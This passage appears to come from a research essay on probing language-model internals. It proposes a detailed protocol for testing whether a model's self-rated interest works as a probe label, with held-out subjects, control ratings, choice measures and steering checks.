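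Preferences inferred from a model's choices may also fail to predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), scores fitted to models' choices between outcomes predicted new choices with over 85 percent accuracy. The study then promised models that a liked or disliked outcome would be funded if their work won a competition, and it reports a gap between the fitted preferences and the models' behaviour. A probe trained on choices may therefore measure little more than what a model picks when asked.

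Measured accuracy is the label with the clearest meaning, but it can replace only self-ratings of confidence. The output of Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers. However, the probe may have relied on signs of difficulty in the question, and a model's accuracy can differ from its own estimate of its chances of being right.

### A protocol for one study

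The following proposal combines several of these designs to test whether a model's interest ratings are good labels for a probe. Interest here means whatever makes the model more likely to continue with a subject when it can choose freely.

1. Choose 100 subjects. For each, write conversations with an enthusiastic and a bored user, and with an explanation task and a formatting task, in three versions. This gives 1,200 conversations in which subject, user mood and task type vary independently.
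2. Assign 60 subjects to training, 20 to choosing settings and 20 to the final test, so that no probe can succeed by recognising a subject.
3. Save the activations from the model's last reply, before any rating question.
4. In separate copies of each conversation, ask for the model's own interest, its focus, the user's interest, the length of the reply, and the interest of another assistant said to have written it. Ask each question on a normal and a reversed scale, convert the expected digits and average them. This takes 12,000 short answers.
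5. In further copies, have the user express no preference and let the model either continue or switch to a neutral subject. Repeat this ten times with the order of the options balanced, and record how often it continues. Measure focus by how often the model ignores an irrelevant aside.
6. Train one probe on each kind of rating and another on the choices. Pick the layer and penalty by how well each interest probe predicts choices on the 20 subjects set aside for this, since the best fit to the ratings may favour a biased layer. Use the same layer for the control probes.
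7. On the test subjects, compare the probes' outputs with the model's choices and its focus, before and after subtracting the control ratings. Then steer new conversations along the interest probe, the user probe and random directions, and record both the ratings and the choices.

The researcher should decide in advance what would count as failure. If the converted ratings from the two scale directions correlate below 0.7, the ratings depend too much on the scale to be worth fitting. If the probe can't predict ratings on new subjects from the activations during the reply, the ratings are unsuitable labels for the state at that time. Martorell and Bianchi's results make this second failure the most likely, and using the activations at the answer instead could merely hide it.

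If the interest probe predicts the ratings, its correlation with the model's choices is the main test. The label fails if the user probe or the other-assistant probe predicts those choices equally well, or if the correlation disappears after subtracting the control ratings. It also fails if the interest probe predicts focus as well as it predicts choices. With 240 test conversations, a correlation near zero is uncertain by about 0.13 either way, and by more if conversations on the same subject resemble each other, so a small difference between probes would be inconclusive.

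Steering could also provide evidence against using ratings as labels. If steering along the interest probe raises the ratings but doesn't change the choices, the probe probably captures how the model produces the number. If the probe trained on choices predicts new choices clearly better than the one trained on ratings, the researcher has no reason to use ratings as labels for this state.
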